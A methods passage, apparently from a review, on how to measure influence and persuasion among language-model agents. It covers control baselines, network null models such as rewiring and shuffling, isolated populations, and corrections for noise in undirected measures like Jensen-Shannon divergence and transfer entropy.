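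The last control keeps the text the same and changes the named sender. In Wang's challenges, for example, the partner, the peer and the CFO used the same words. When they asked the GPT-6 and Claude models for a higher estimate, the partner's effect was 20.1 percentage points larger than the CFO's. The re-ask baseline cancels in that difference, so it measures the effect of the sender's position alone.

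Batra and colleagues ran a stricter version in MAD Bench. They swapped the text labelled as the receiver's own previous answer with the text labelled as a peer's, without changing the wording of either. All three models favoured whichever text was labelled as their own. The shift in m was 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. If a model had initially assigned the two answers equal probability, shifts of this size would have raised the probability of the text labelled as its own to between 68% and 79%. Moving the slot for the model's own answer elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect, so the order of the texts can't explain the result.

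However, the swap labels the peer's text as the receiver's own and the receiver's text as the peer's. The shift could occur because the receiver favors text labeled as its own earlier answer, because it discounts text labeled as another agent's, or for both reasons.

Labels can also carry useful information. In another test, the researchers introduced the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and described its record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. Changing the record from poor to strong raised m by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model, while the professor's title raised it by 0.01 to 0.79. It is sensible for a receiver to pay more attention to an agent with a good record. The control shows that the label caused the change, but whether the change was a mistake depends on whether the label was true and relevant.

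### Comparing with human or non-AI persuasion

Some evaluations compare a model's messages with human-written messages or with other persuasion, such as advertising. This comparison doesn't provide a no-influence baseline, because people and advertisements also influence their audience. Suppose receivers adopt the sender's answer 16% of the time when asked again without an argument, 28% after a human-written argument and 30% after a model-written one. The model's effect is 14 percentage points relative to the re-ask control and 2 points relative to the human argument.

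A difference of zero from human writing would mean that the model is as persuasive as the writers, who may be very persuasive or hardly persuasive at all. The 2-point difference could come from effects of 14 points for the model and 12 for the writers, or from effects of 2 and 0. Adding the re-ask control shows that the effects were 14 and 12, so an evaluator can say that the model's effect was about 1.2 times the human one.

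The choice of control depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A developer that wants to know whether its model sways users at all needs a zero-influence control. To find out whether releasing the model would add to the persuasion people already face, the developer also needs a human or non-AI comparison. With a human comparison, the result also depends on who wrote the messages, how long the writers had and whether they were trying to persuade.

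Aldahoul and colleagues use a non-AI comparison of this kind. They compare the average effect of their conversations, 3.5 percentage points, with the effects of 0.7 to 2.3 points on vote choice found in earlier experiments on campaign advertising. They conclude that the models' influence was at least as large, but note that they measured support for a policy rather than vote choice.

The comparison has two other weak points. The 3.5-point average combines models instructed to argue for a side with models that weren't, whose estimated effect was −0.2 points. A different mix would have produced a different average, so the figure reflects this experiment's design as much as the models. The paper also defines its main estimate as the difference between the conservative and liberal arms, which combines two pushes in opposite directions, while an advertisement's effect is usually a single push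 measured against people who didn't see it. A like-for-like comparison would measure each arm against the group that had no conversation.

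## Null models for influence in networks

The controls described so far need a second run in which the receiver doesn't hear from the sender. An evaluator studying many connected agents may have only a record of who read whom and how each agent's answers changed. The usual substitute is a null model, which randomises part of the record and preserves the rest to show how much agreement the preserved part would produce by itself. The comparison can mislead when the randomisation removes other causes of agreement along with influence.

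### Why connected agents move together

Suppose agent B reads agent A's answers and tends to change its own answer soon after A does. B may be following A, but there are other explanations. A developer may have connected them because both handle medical questions, and similar models tend to revise in similar ways. A search tool may have returned the same new document to both. Or both may be copies of one model, which would often make the same revision even without contact.

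Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form connections. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also change both students' weight, so one friend's weight seems to affect the other's. People who know each other also often share surroundings that expose them to the same things, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

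Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, they may have become friends through a shared love of thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them. Holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example was affecting him.

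Their main result is that, in general, records of behaviour can't separate influence from homophily on traits the researcher hasn't observed. The argument assumes that each individual has lasting hidden traits, that these traits affect who is connected to whom, and that they also affect later behaviour. Direct influence, if there is any, travels only along connections. Now suppose A and B are connected:

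- A's earlier behaviour gives some information about A's hidden traits.
- Because similar individuals connect, A's traits give some information about B's.
- B's traits help to determine B's later behaviour.

A's earlier behaviour therefore predicts B's later behaviour, even if B never responds to A. Neither adjusting for B's own earlier behaviour nor assuming that all the relationships are linear solves the problem. To estimate influence, a researcher has to observe either the traits that affect behaviour or those that affect connections, or else make very strong assumptions about the form of the process.

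Researchers have tried to measure enough traits to separate influence from similarity between contacts. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a 2009 study by Aral and colleagues, who used 46 characteristics to match users of a messaging service with similar users whose contacts had not adopted a new product. The matching accounts for similarity on those characteristics, but any remaining hidden similarity still counts as influence. In 2023, McFowland and Shalizi published a different approach that infers the hidden traits from the network itself (listed in Shalizi's reading list *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*).

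Evaluators of agents can often decide which agents read which others. If they assign these connections at random, hidden traits can't affect who is connected to whom, so homophily disappears apart from chance similarities. Shared events and shared training can still make connected agents behave alike, but they affect unconnected agents too.

An evaluator can reintroduce confounding by basing agents' starting beliefs on their positions in the network. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) did this in five networks taken from Twitter. In runs with a single persuader, which always held a belief of 1.0, the other agents started between 0.1 and 0.9, and those closest to the persuader started highest. Across four models, one more direct exposure to the persuader was associated with a belief change of between −0.0007 and +0.0007 in the next round. Agents near the persuader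 probably saw more of its posts but had less room to move towards its belief, which could have hidden some influence. The paper describes its estimates as associations and leaves a test with randomly assigned starting beliefs to future work.

### Acne, headaches and height

In 2007 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that obesity appeared to spread between friends. In 2008 Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher applied this kind of analysis to outcomes that friends should not be able to pass on. This is a negative control, a test in which a sound method should find no effect. Using data on American adolescents, they estimated that having a friend with acne multiplied a person's odds of acne by 1.62, and having a friend with headaches multiplied the odds of headaches by 1.47. Each extra inch in a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in the person's own. When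 Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for shared surroundings, the effects shrank and were no longer significant.

The evidence is weaker for acne and headaches than for height. Their odds ratios had 95% confidence intervals of 0.91 to 2.89 and 0.93 to 2.33, and both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. Friends might also affect how readily someone reports a headache. Height is the cleanest control, and it showed a clear apparent effect.

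In defence of the obesity research, Christakis and Fowler didn't rely only on similarity between friends. They also used the direction of friendship, a test described below. In 2012 VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued that "flawed" network analyses can, under some conditions, still give a valid test of whether there is any contagion at all. Their argument doesn't validate the estimated size of an effect. The height result shows that the method can report contagion where there is none, so a positive result needs further support, but it doesn't rule out that obesity spreads.

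Shalizi and Thomas mention another kind of negative control, from a 2008 study by Felix Elwert and Christakis. The researcher compares the person who might influence B with a third person who is just as similar to B but can't influence B. Any apparent influence from the third person measures the confounding, so only the first person's apparent influence above that level counts as influence. For agents, the third party could be another copy of the sender's model that answered the same question in a different run and whose message B never saw.

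### Rewiring, shuffling and reversing

Three common null models randomise different parts of the record.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Every agent's behaviour and number of connections | Who is connected to whom | Connected agents move together no more than randomly connected ones |
| Shuffled activation times | The network, the set of agents that acted, and the list of times | Which agent acted at which time | The timing of an agent's action is unrelated to its friends' timing |
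| Edge reversal | Who is connected, who acted, and when | The direction of each connection | Direction makes no difference to the association |

To rewire a network without changing any agent's degree (its number of connections), the evaluator picks two connections at random, say A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. The evaluator rejects any swap that would connect an agent to itself or duplicate an existing connection. After many swaps, each agent has as many neighbours as before, but they are mostly different agents. The evaluator then recalculates the influence measure using the original answers and the new neighbours, and repeats the procedure for several rewired networks.

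Keeping the degrees matters because an average over 20 neighbours is steadier than an average over two, and well-connected agents may also behave differently. But rewiring removes both homophily and influence. If similar agents were already connected, their movements will match more closely in the real network than in the rewired ones, even without influence. An evaluator can reduce this problem by allowing only swaps that preserve the mix of models among each agent's neighbours, but this controls only for similarities the evaluator knows about.

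Modularity, a standard measure of how far a network divides into groups, uses the same comparison. It is the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share expected if connections were random but the degrees stayed the same. In a network with m connections, the expected number between two agents with degrees kᵢ and kⱼ is about

kᵢkⱼ / (2m)

With 30 connections placed at random, agents with degrees 4 and 6 would have an expected 0.4 connections between them. If 70% of connections join copies of the same model and random connection would give 50%, modularity is 0.20. Dividing by 1 minus the expected share gives 0.40, a score with the same form as kappa. This high value means that copies of the same model tend to be connected, but it doesn't measure whether they influence each other.

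The shuffle test comes from Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian, in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks* (2008), who studied when users of the photo site Flickr first used particular tags. They estimated the probability p that a user starts using a tag at a given time from a, the number of the user's friends who already use it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α ln(a + 1) + β

A large α means users with more active friends are more likely to start using the tag. The researchers then kept the network and the set of users who adopted the tag fixed, shuffled the adoption times among those users, and estimated α again. If the two values are close, the test detects no influence.

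The test works because similar tastes alone may lead friends to adopt the same tag, but give no reason for one to adopt just after the other. If adoption times are independent, someone with three friends who all adopt is equally likely to adopt first, second, third or fourth. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, α stays close to its expected value in large networks, so shuffling should hardly change it. On Flickr they found considerable correlation between friends' tagging, but the test didn't show that influence caused it.

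The shuffle test assumes that outside causes may affect who adopts a tag, but not when. A shared event can violate this assumption. If two friends photograph the same festival and upload their pictures that weekend, their tagging times will be close together even though neither copied the other. Shuffling times across the whole network separates them, so α falls and the test reports influence. The same would happen if agents all received a new document in the third round of a discussion and changed their answers then.

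Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also tried an edge-reversal test, inspired by the obesity study. When B reads A but A doesn't read B, influence can travel only from A to B. The evaluator estimates the association between an agent's behaviour and the earlier behaviour of the agents it reads, then reverses every connection and estimates it again. If a shared cause affects both agents equally, reversal should change the estimate little. A weaker association after reversal suggests influence in the original direction.

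Shalizi and Thomas showed that this inference can also fail. In their simulated network, each person has a hidden trait between 0 and 1. Two people with identical traits have a 50% chance of being potential friends, and two at opposite ends have about a 5% chance. The trait affects everyone's behaviour over time, but nobody influences anyone else. The association is still stronger in one direction than in the other. This can happen when the people others name as friends differ systematically from those who name them, and when the trait's effect on behaviour varies across its range.

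Agents could easily meet the first condition. Suppose weaker models read the output of stronger ones, and the stronger ones usually find the right answer a round earlier. The stronger models' answers will predict the weaker models' later answers, but not the other way round, even if the weaker ones ignore everything they read.

### A lesson from animal networks

Biologists have had a useful dispute about whether a popular null model randomises the wrong thing. They often build networks from records of which animals appear together, then ask whether animals with a trait such as boldness have more associates. The test in dispute, the datastream permutation, swaps animals between the observed groups while keeping the size of each group and the number of times each animal was seen. The researcher then checks whether the relationship between boldness and number of associates is stronger in the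 real network than in the permuted ones.

In 2021 Michael Weiss and colleagues showed that this null model tests whether the animals mix at random, not whether boldness is related to the number of associates. The swaps produce randomly mixed networks, but real animals rarely mix that way. Some may be much more sociable than others for reasons unrelated to boldness. The number of associates then varies more in the real network than in the permuted ones, so a chance relationship between boldness and number of associates can look significant. In the researchers' simulations, the false positive rate approached 50% in some cases, when it should have been 5%. Shuffling the boldness scores among the animals without changing the network kept the rate near 5%.

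Suppose chance relationships have twice the standard deviation in the real network that they have in the permuted networks. If a researcher sets the limits for a 5% test from the permuted networks, they will find a "significant" relationship about 33% of the time when there is none.

Damien Farine and Gerald Carter replied in 2022 that shuffling the animals' traits can also mislead, for instance when researchers see bold animals more often and therefore record more associates for them. They proposed using both permutations, the first to correct each animal's score for how researchers observed it and the second to test whether the trait is related to the corrected score.

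An evaluator could make the same mistake with agents by taking a difference between the real network and rewired ones as proof that some agents have more influence than others. That difference could exist even if every agent had the same influence. To test whether influence varies between agents, the evaluator would have to keep the network and shuffle the labels that identify the agents.

### CoevolveSim

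*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies et al., 2026) uses rewiring to measure influence among language models. Its simulation, CoevolveSim, puts 48 agents in a network and prompts each to judge whether a medical statement, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", is correct, incorrect or neither. In each of ten further rounds, each agent sees how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their social roles, and answers again. The study measures an agent's belief from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options.

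The experiment covered 20 statements on 32 networks in four scenarios, for a total of 2,560 runs. All the models had 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama-3 family. In two scenarios every agent used the same general model, and in the other two, most agents used one of 14 versions specialised in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics. A role such as "chemist" was a label in the prompt and might not match the model's speciality.

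Suppose an agent's belief moves towards "correct" in round 3. Its influence score takes the average distance its neighbours move in the same direction in round 4, and subtracts the average for the neighbours it would have had in 20 rewired networks. If the two averages are 0.05 and 0.03, that round contributes 0.02. The final score is a weighted average over rounds, with more weight on those in which the agent itself moved further.

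| Scenario | Mean influence score (95% interval) | Change in consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same role | −0.001 (−0.006 to 0.004) | −0.01 |
| Same model, random roles | 0.010 (0.005 to 0.015) | +0.03 |
| Specialised models, random roles | 0.023 (0.018 to 0.028) | +0.18 |
| Specialised models, matching roles | 0.018 (0.012 to 0.023) | +0.15 |

Consensus is the share of agents that hold the most common answer. Introducing specialised models raised it from about 0.70 to 0.88, a much larger change than assigning roles produced. The effect of roles was not significant, but 65% of the runs with random roles began in full agreement, which left little room for consensus to rise.

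The influence scores are small. The highest average score is 0.023, while moving all of an agent's probability from one answer to another would be a distance of 1.41. Adding roles and adding specialised models raised the score by similar amounts. Specialised models also made some agents consistently more influential than others, though these differences explained only 5.75% of the variation in scores with random roles and 2.95% with matching roles.

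CoevolveSim avoids much of the homophily problem because the researchers placed almost all the models and roles at random. Even so, Savcisens and colleagues describe their score as a measure of association, not causation. One reason for caution is that connected agents often share neighbours. If A and B both read C, C may move them in the same direction, and B may move a round later because C's signal also reaches it by a longer route. Rewiring breaks up these shared neighbourhoods, so some of C's influence can be counted in A's score.

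### What the rewired neighbours have already heard

The scenario with identical agents shows how influence can occur even when the score is near zero. All 48 agents start with the same belief because they use the same model and receive the same prompt. Sampling can't change that belief later because the researchers read it directly from the model's probabilities. The agents' beliefs still moved by an average of 0.027 per round once they saw summaries of their neighbours' answers. They were responding to the summaries, though possibly to their presence rather than their content. The influence score doesn't capture this movement because all the agents moved in nearly the same way, so each agent was as closely aligned with rewired neighbours as with its real ones.

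More generally, rewired neighbours are a poor stand-in for agents without influence, because they belong to the same discussion. Some of them are the agent's real neighbours, which the random swaps have reconnected to it. Others may have received its influence through intermediaries. Let f be the share of rewired neighbours that are also real neighbours, d the movement that direct contact causes, and g the movement that reaches unconnected agents indirectly. Any drift that affects everyone equally cancels, which leaves

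expected score = (1 − f)(d − g)

In eight of CoevolveSim's networks, agents averaged about 14 neighbours out of a possible 47, so f was roughly 0.30. If direct contact moves neighbours by 0.040 and has no effect on anyone else, the expected score is 0.028. If indirect influence also moves the other agents by 0.020, the expected score falls to 0.014, about a third of the movement that direct contact caused.

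CoevolveSim limits indirect influence by measuring only one round ahead. An agent's move in round 3 can reach only its neighbours in round 4. But the effects of its earlier moves may already have spread further, and in these dense networks most agents are within two steps of each other. If an agent keeps moving in the same direction, the unconnected agents used as the baseline may be responding to its earlier moves.

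In a fully connected group, f is 1 and the expected score is always zero. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, all read one another, as in many debate experiments. Swapping the ends of A–B and B–C would connect B to itself, and every other pair of connections has the same problem. Only one network gives each of the three agents two neighbours, so rewiring returns the original network.

The other two null models fail here too. Reversing the connections changes nothing because every connection already runs both ways. Shuffling the times at which the agents changed their answers only reassigns those times among agents with the same neighbours, so α stays exactly the same. The shuffle test would therefore detect no influence even if two agents copied the third every time.

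Given many runs of the same question, an evaluator can compare an agent B, which debated A in one run, with an agent in another run that uses the same model as B but never read A's messages. This keeps the question and the model the same and removes contact with A. The comparison still misses influence that is the same in every run. If A's model persuades every group of the same answer, the agents in the other groups will have moved to that answer too.

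### Changing one agent and running the network again

An evaluator who can rerun the system doesn't have to rely on randomising old data. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) run the same network with and without a disturbance at one agent. They score each agent from 0 to 10 on how strongly it endorses a value, such as preserving one's public image. They disturb an agent by adding replies from other models prompted to endorse or reject that value strongly.

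The system's susceptibility is the average absolute change in the final agents' scores, divided by the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance would move the first agent from 5 to 10 and a final agent moves from 5 to 6, the susceptibility is 1/5, or 0.2. The baseline comes from the undisturbed run, so the method works in a fully connected group. Liu and colleagues used it on networks with five agents in each layer, where every agent read all the agents in the previous layer. The disturbance persisted through the layers for a value on which single agents closely followed their peers, but soon faded for one on which they were more resistant.

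This baseline already includes ordinary influence between the agents, so it shows what one disturbed agent adds to a discussion but not how much the discussion itself changed the agents' answers. Measuring the effect of the discussion requires a comparison with agents that never had any contact.

### Isolated populations in the Music Lab experiment

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds". In all but one world, participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with visible download counts than in the one without them.

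Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 language models. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw 48 titles of newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had 17 separate worlds:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | What agents saw |
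|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with recommendation counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ordered by recommendation count, with the counts shown |

That is 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Rewiring would be useless here because each agent in an influence world saw totals that included every earlier agent. The agents were also copies of one model, so they would often have recommended the same songs without any contact, and the independent world measures this shared taste directly.

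Shared taste greatly changes the baseline. Hashemi and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs receive equally many recommendations and approaches 1 when one song receives them all.

| Population | Gini without influence | Increase with weak influence | Increase with strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (5) | 0.528 | +0.129 | +0.194 |
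| Other models (8) | 0.395 | +0.342 | +0.443 |
| People in Music Lab | 0.187 | +0.153 | +0.311 |

Under strong influence, inequality averaged 0.722 for the reasoning models and roughly 0.50 for people. But more than two-thirds of the models' inequality was present without influence, and influence increased it less than it did in people. An evaluator who compared only the two figures under strong influence would wrongly conclude that the reasoning models followed the crowd more than people did.

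A second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds. Two worlds without influence would still differ somewhat by chance. To estimate this baseline, the researchers split the independent population at random into two groups of 720, the size of an influence world, and averaged the difference over 1,000 splits. The baseline was 0.28 percentage points. Under strong influence, the average difference was 2.39 points, which is more than an average song's share (2.1%) and over half the maximum possible difference (4.2 points).

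Here too, the baseline has to come from the same setup as the measurement. When agents could choose 12 songs instead of four, unpredictability under strong influence fell from 2.39 to 2.01 points, and the chance baseline fell from 0.28 to 0.16. Unpredictability therefore rose from an average of 8.6 times the baseline to 13.0 times, even though the gap between them narrowed. With the old baseline, the ratio would have appeared to fall as well.

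Both influence conditions also moved the results for all 13 models significantly away from the songs that agents preferred when they chose independently. This shift tended to be smaller in models that scored higher on a general test of ability. In Music Lab, people's later choices moved back towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices did not consistently move back, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

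The comparison with people is only approximate. The models read lyrics and made recommendations, while the people listened to different songs and downloaded them. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Ordering the list by popularity would therefore have led people to favor popular songs even if they had ignored the download counts. Comparing worlds within the same model avoids these problems, and the weak condition isolates the effect of the counts because the order remained random.

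An isolation baseline shows how much influence there was in a population, but not which agents had it. Hashemi and colleagues tested for the effect of early agents by correlating songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, this correlation was 0.998, while the correlation between songs' shares in the influence worlds and in the independent world was 0.118. Those 30 agents almost completely determined the later ranking. For GPT-5, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.889 and 0.815. Its early and late agents may have agreed largely because they had the same taste. Calculating the early-to-late correlation in the independent world would show how much agreement to expect without influence.

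## Measures that count any change as influence

Any measure that records the size of a change but not its direction counts chance variation as influence. Absolute shifts, answer-change rates and distances between probability distributions can't fall below zero, so a receiver's accidental rises and falls add up instead of cancelling, and the score is positive even if nobody has influenced the receiver. In the song experiment, chance alone made two worlds differ by 0.28 percentage points per song.

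### How much noise alone produces

Suppose an evaluator asks a receiver the same two-option question ten times before a message and ten times after it, then compares the shares of A answers. The receiver's true probability of answering A is 0.5 throughout. One set might contain six As and the other four, a difference of 0.2. Over many repetitions the signed difference averages zero, but the absolute difference averages 0.18.

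With n draws on each side and a true probability of p, the expected absolute difference is roughly

2 √(p(1 − p) / (πn))

| True probability of answering A | 10 draws each | 40 draws each | 100 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quadrupling the number of draws halves the noise, and a receiver that always gives the same answer produces none. Adding questions doesn't lower the average absolute difference, which is still 0.18 over 1,000 such coin-flip questions, with a narrow confidence interval. With a single draw on each side, the measure is the answer-change rate, which is 50% for a coin-flip receiver.

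Tallying rises and falls separately only splits the noise between them. With ten draws on each side, noise alone makes the rises average about 0.09 and the falls about the same. An evaluator could mistake the rises for persuasion and the falls for backfire.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

For questions with several options, evaluators often compare the receiver's whole distribution of answers before the message, P, with the one after it, Q. Jensen-Shannon divergence does this through the midpoint of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

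JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P / M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as M becomes a worse description of answers drawn from P. The Jensen-Shannon value stays the same when P and Q are swapped, and *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives its range as 0 to log 2. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1 bit, which P and Q reach when they have no answer in common.

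Suppose a message raises a receiver's probability of answering A from 50% to 80%. The midpoint is 65%, and the KL divergences of the original and new distributions from it are 0.068 and 0.078 bits. Their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.073 bits. It would also be 0.073 bits if the message had lowered the probability to 20%, so the score doesn't show whether the receiver moved towards the sender's answer or away from it.

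That calculation uses the true probabilities. If the evaluator estimates them from ten draws before and ten after, a receiver whose true probability stays at 50% scores 0.04 bits on average. With four equally likely options, the average is 0.13 bits. Noise on a four-option question can therefore exceed the true divergence for a move from 50% to 80% on a two-option question.

An evaluator can measure this noise by comparing two sets of answers collected with no message in between. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) measures a model's variability by calculating the divergence between independent samples from it. The paper also calculates divergence separately for the most likely answers, which stabilise quickly, and for the rest, where it tends to be higher. The same comparison would give a baseline for an influence score, provided each sample has as many draws as in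 the real test.

### Size without direction

Researchers used undirected measures of influence between agents before language-model debates existed. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play games and gave them an extra reward for changing what other agents did. To calculate the reward, they asked how the receiver would have acted if the sender had acted differently:

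influence = KL( p(receiver's action | sender's action) ‖ p(receiver's action) )

The second distribution averages over all the actions the sender might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a sender is equally likely to recommend A or B, and the receiver picks A 80% of the time after hearing "A" and 40% after hearing "B". The average is 60%, and the influence is 0.13 bits for recommending A and 0.12 bits for recommending B. A contrarian receiver that picks A 40% of the time after hearing "A" and 80% after hearing "B" gives the same average influence.

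This baseline also differs from a no-message baseline. If a receiver picks A 30% of the time without a message and 90% of the time after any message, the influence score is zero, because the sender's choice of message makes no difference.

In two games about harvesting apples, groups with the influence reward collected more than groups without it. One agent learned to move only when apples were available, so others could learn from its movements about apples they couldn't see. But Jaques and colleagues warned that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise points out that the reward ignores whether the effect benefits anyone.

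A more recent persuasion score, from Roy (2025), *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, has the same limitation. Nine open models took turns as persuader and skeptic, with assigned personas, in arguments about statements from tweets on the war in Ukraine. Roy measured the skeptic's belief with five differently worded questions before and after each argument, scaled each set of five scores to sum to 1, and took the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets. Roy computed the scores from the model's answer probabilities instead of sampled answers, which avoids the noise of a small sample.

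Roy chose the measure to capture "the magnitude of belief change, not its direction". An earlier benchmark, ConvinceMe, multiplied the same divergence by +1 if belief rose and −1 if it fell. In Roy's experiment, the persuaders could argue for or against each statement, so the evaluator would have needed to record which side the persuader took as well as the sign. Under Roy's measure, a skeptic that moves away from the persuader's position raises the persuader's score as much as one that moves toward it.

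The best persuader, Mistral-Nemo, averaged about 0.15, roughly 26% above the weakest. The skeptics differed far more, from about 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 0.25 for Phi-3-mini. Some skeptics may be easier to persuade, but some may just react more to any long text, and Roy had no placebo message to tell the two apart. If a placebo produced a score of 0.10 and the effects were additive, subtracting the placebo score would leave the best and weakest persuaders at about 0.05 and 0.02, so the best would score more than twice as high as the weakest.

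### Permutation baselines

An evaluator can also estimate the noise by shuffling the data. In the ten-draw example, this means pooling all 20 answers, randomly splitting them into a "before" set and an "after" set, recalculating the difference, and repeating this many times. If the message had no effect, the real difference should look like the shuffled ones.

Suppose the receiver answers A in five of ten answers before the message and eight of ten after it, an absolute difference of 0.30. Random splits of the same 20 answers into two groups of ten give an average difference of 0.18, and 35% of them give 0.30 or more. The corrected value is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, but the evidence for any effect is weak. If the counts had been six and seven, the difference would have been 0.10 and the corrected value −0.08.

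*Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, uses permutations because its accuracy and overlap measures are above zero even for random associations. Batra and colleagues do the same for statistics that are positive by construction, such as the spread between types of question. They shuffle the label they are testing but keep all the answers to each question together.

Subtracting the shuffled average makes the expected score zero when there is no influence, but it can distort the size of a real effect. If the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, ten draws from each condition give an average absolute difference of about 0.31. Subtracting the shuffled average of about 0.17 leaves 0.14, less than half the real shift of 0.30. The subtraction works better for Jensen-Shannon divergence, where noise adds to a real change instead of partly overlapping with it. In this example, the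 corrected divergence averages about 0.08 bits, close to the true 0.073.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next answer, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts:

TE(A→B) = H(B's next answer | B's past) − H(B's next answer | B's past and A's past)

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely and 0 bits if the answer is certain.

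When an evaluator estimates both terms from observed frequencies, the result can't be negative. Consider eight rounds in which B had just said yes. B says yes again in four of them and no in the other four, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Now divide the rounds by A's previous answer, which was also yes four times and no four times. Even if A has no effect on B, the division will often appear to explain some of B's answers:

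| B's answers in the two groups of four rounds | Share of shuffles | Transfer entropy | After subtracting the shuffled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes and two no in each | 51% | 0 | −0.11 |
| Three yes in one, one in the other | 46% | 0.19 | +0.07 |
| Four yes in one, none in the other | 3% | 1.00 | +0.89 |

The shuffled average is 0.11 bits. Marschinski and Kantz introduced the subtraction in 2002 under the name effective transfer entropy, and *Reducing the Bias of Causality Measures* (2011) averages over many shuffles instead of relying on one. The result can be negative, as in the top row, when A's answers explain less about B's than random ones usually would. *Entropy Analysis of Financial Time Series* (2018) gives this explanation for the negative values in its study of exchange rates. They don't mean that one currency pushed the other in the opposite direction, because transfer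 entropy doesn't measure direction of movement.

The bias can be large. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, simulated pairs of two-valued series and divided transfer entropy by its maximum. When noise had overwhelmed the connection between the series, the result was still about 0.35 for series of 100 steps and 0.05 for series of 1,000. The bias grows with the number of possible values and the number of past steps used in the calculation. Debates between agents often last only a few rounds, so an evaluator would have to pool many debates to get a usable estimate.

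Kirkley proposes a correction that doesn't need shuffling. It takes the information saved in predicting B and subtracts the extra information needed to describe how A's past and B's answers fit together. The result is negative when the description takes more information than it saves. The choice of correction can change how many links are found. Among 18 air-quality stations in Hong Kong, permutation tests at the 5% level found 93 of 306 possible directed links, while about 15 would be expected by chance if no station helped to predict another. Adjusting for the number of tests left 32, and Kirkley's measure was stricter still.

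As with the shuffle test for networks, a trend that two agents share can pass for influence, because shuffling breaks up the trend. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names this problem in its title. Some researchers replace plain shuffles with artificial series that keep the source's own pattern over time. *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* (2026) uses 999 of them for each pair. These series may still lose a trend that the source shares with another series.

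Even a well-corrected value measures prediction, not persuasion. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) used a language model to calculate how much easier one speaker's words are to predict when the model can read the other speaker's earlier turns. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the figure was 1.70 bits per token (a word or word fragment) from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. These figures do not show whether the listener agreed, because a refusal can depend on the request as much as a promise to donate does. Personal stories and appeals to credibility were associated with lower values, but Goodall and colleagues do not conclude that these strategies persuade less.

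### Groups that never exchange messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used shuffled data to test whether groups of agents coordinate. In each group, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and never saw one another's guesses. Riedl gave 200 groups plain instructions, another 200 plain instructions and personas, and a third 200 personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

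In one test, Riedl examined whether a group's total error predicted its next error better than the agents' separate guesses did. Riedl shuffled the rounds in short blocks and subtracted the median of 200 shuffles from the observed value. With linear trends removed, the median corrected value was +0.07, but more than a quarter of the groups had values below zero. Only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence for coordination on this test therefore comes from all the groups taken together, for which the result was highly significant.

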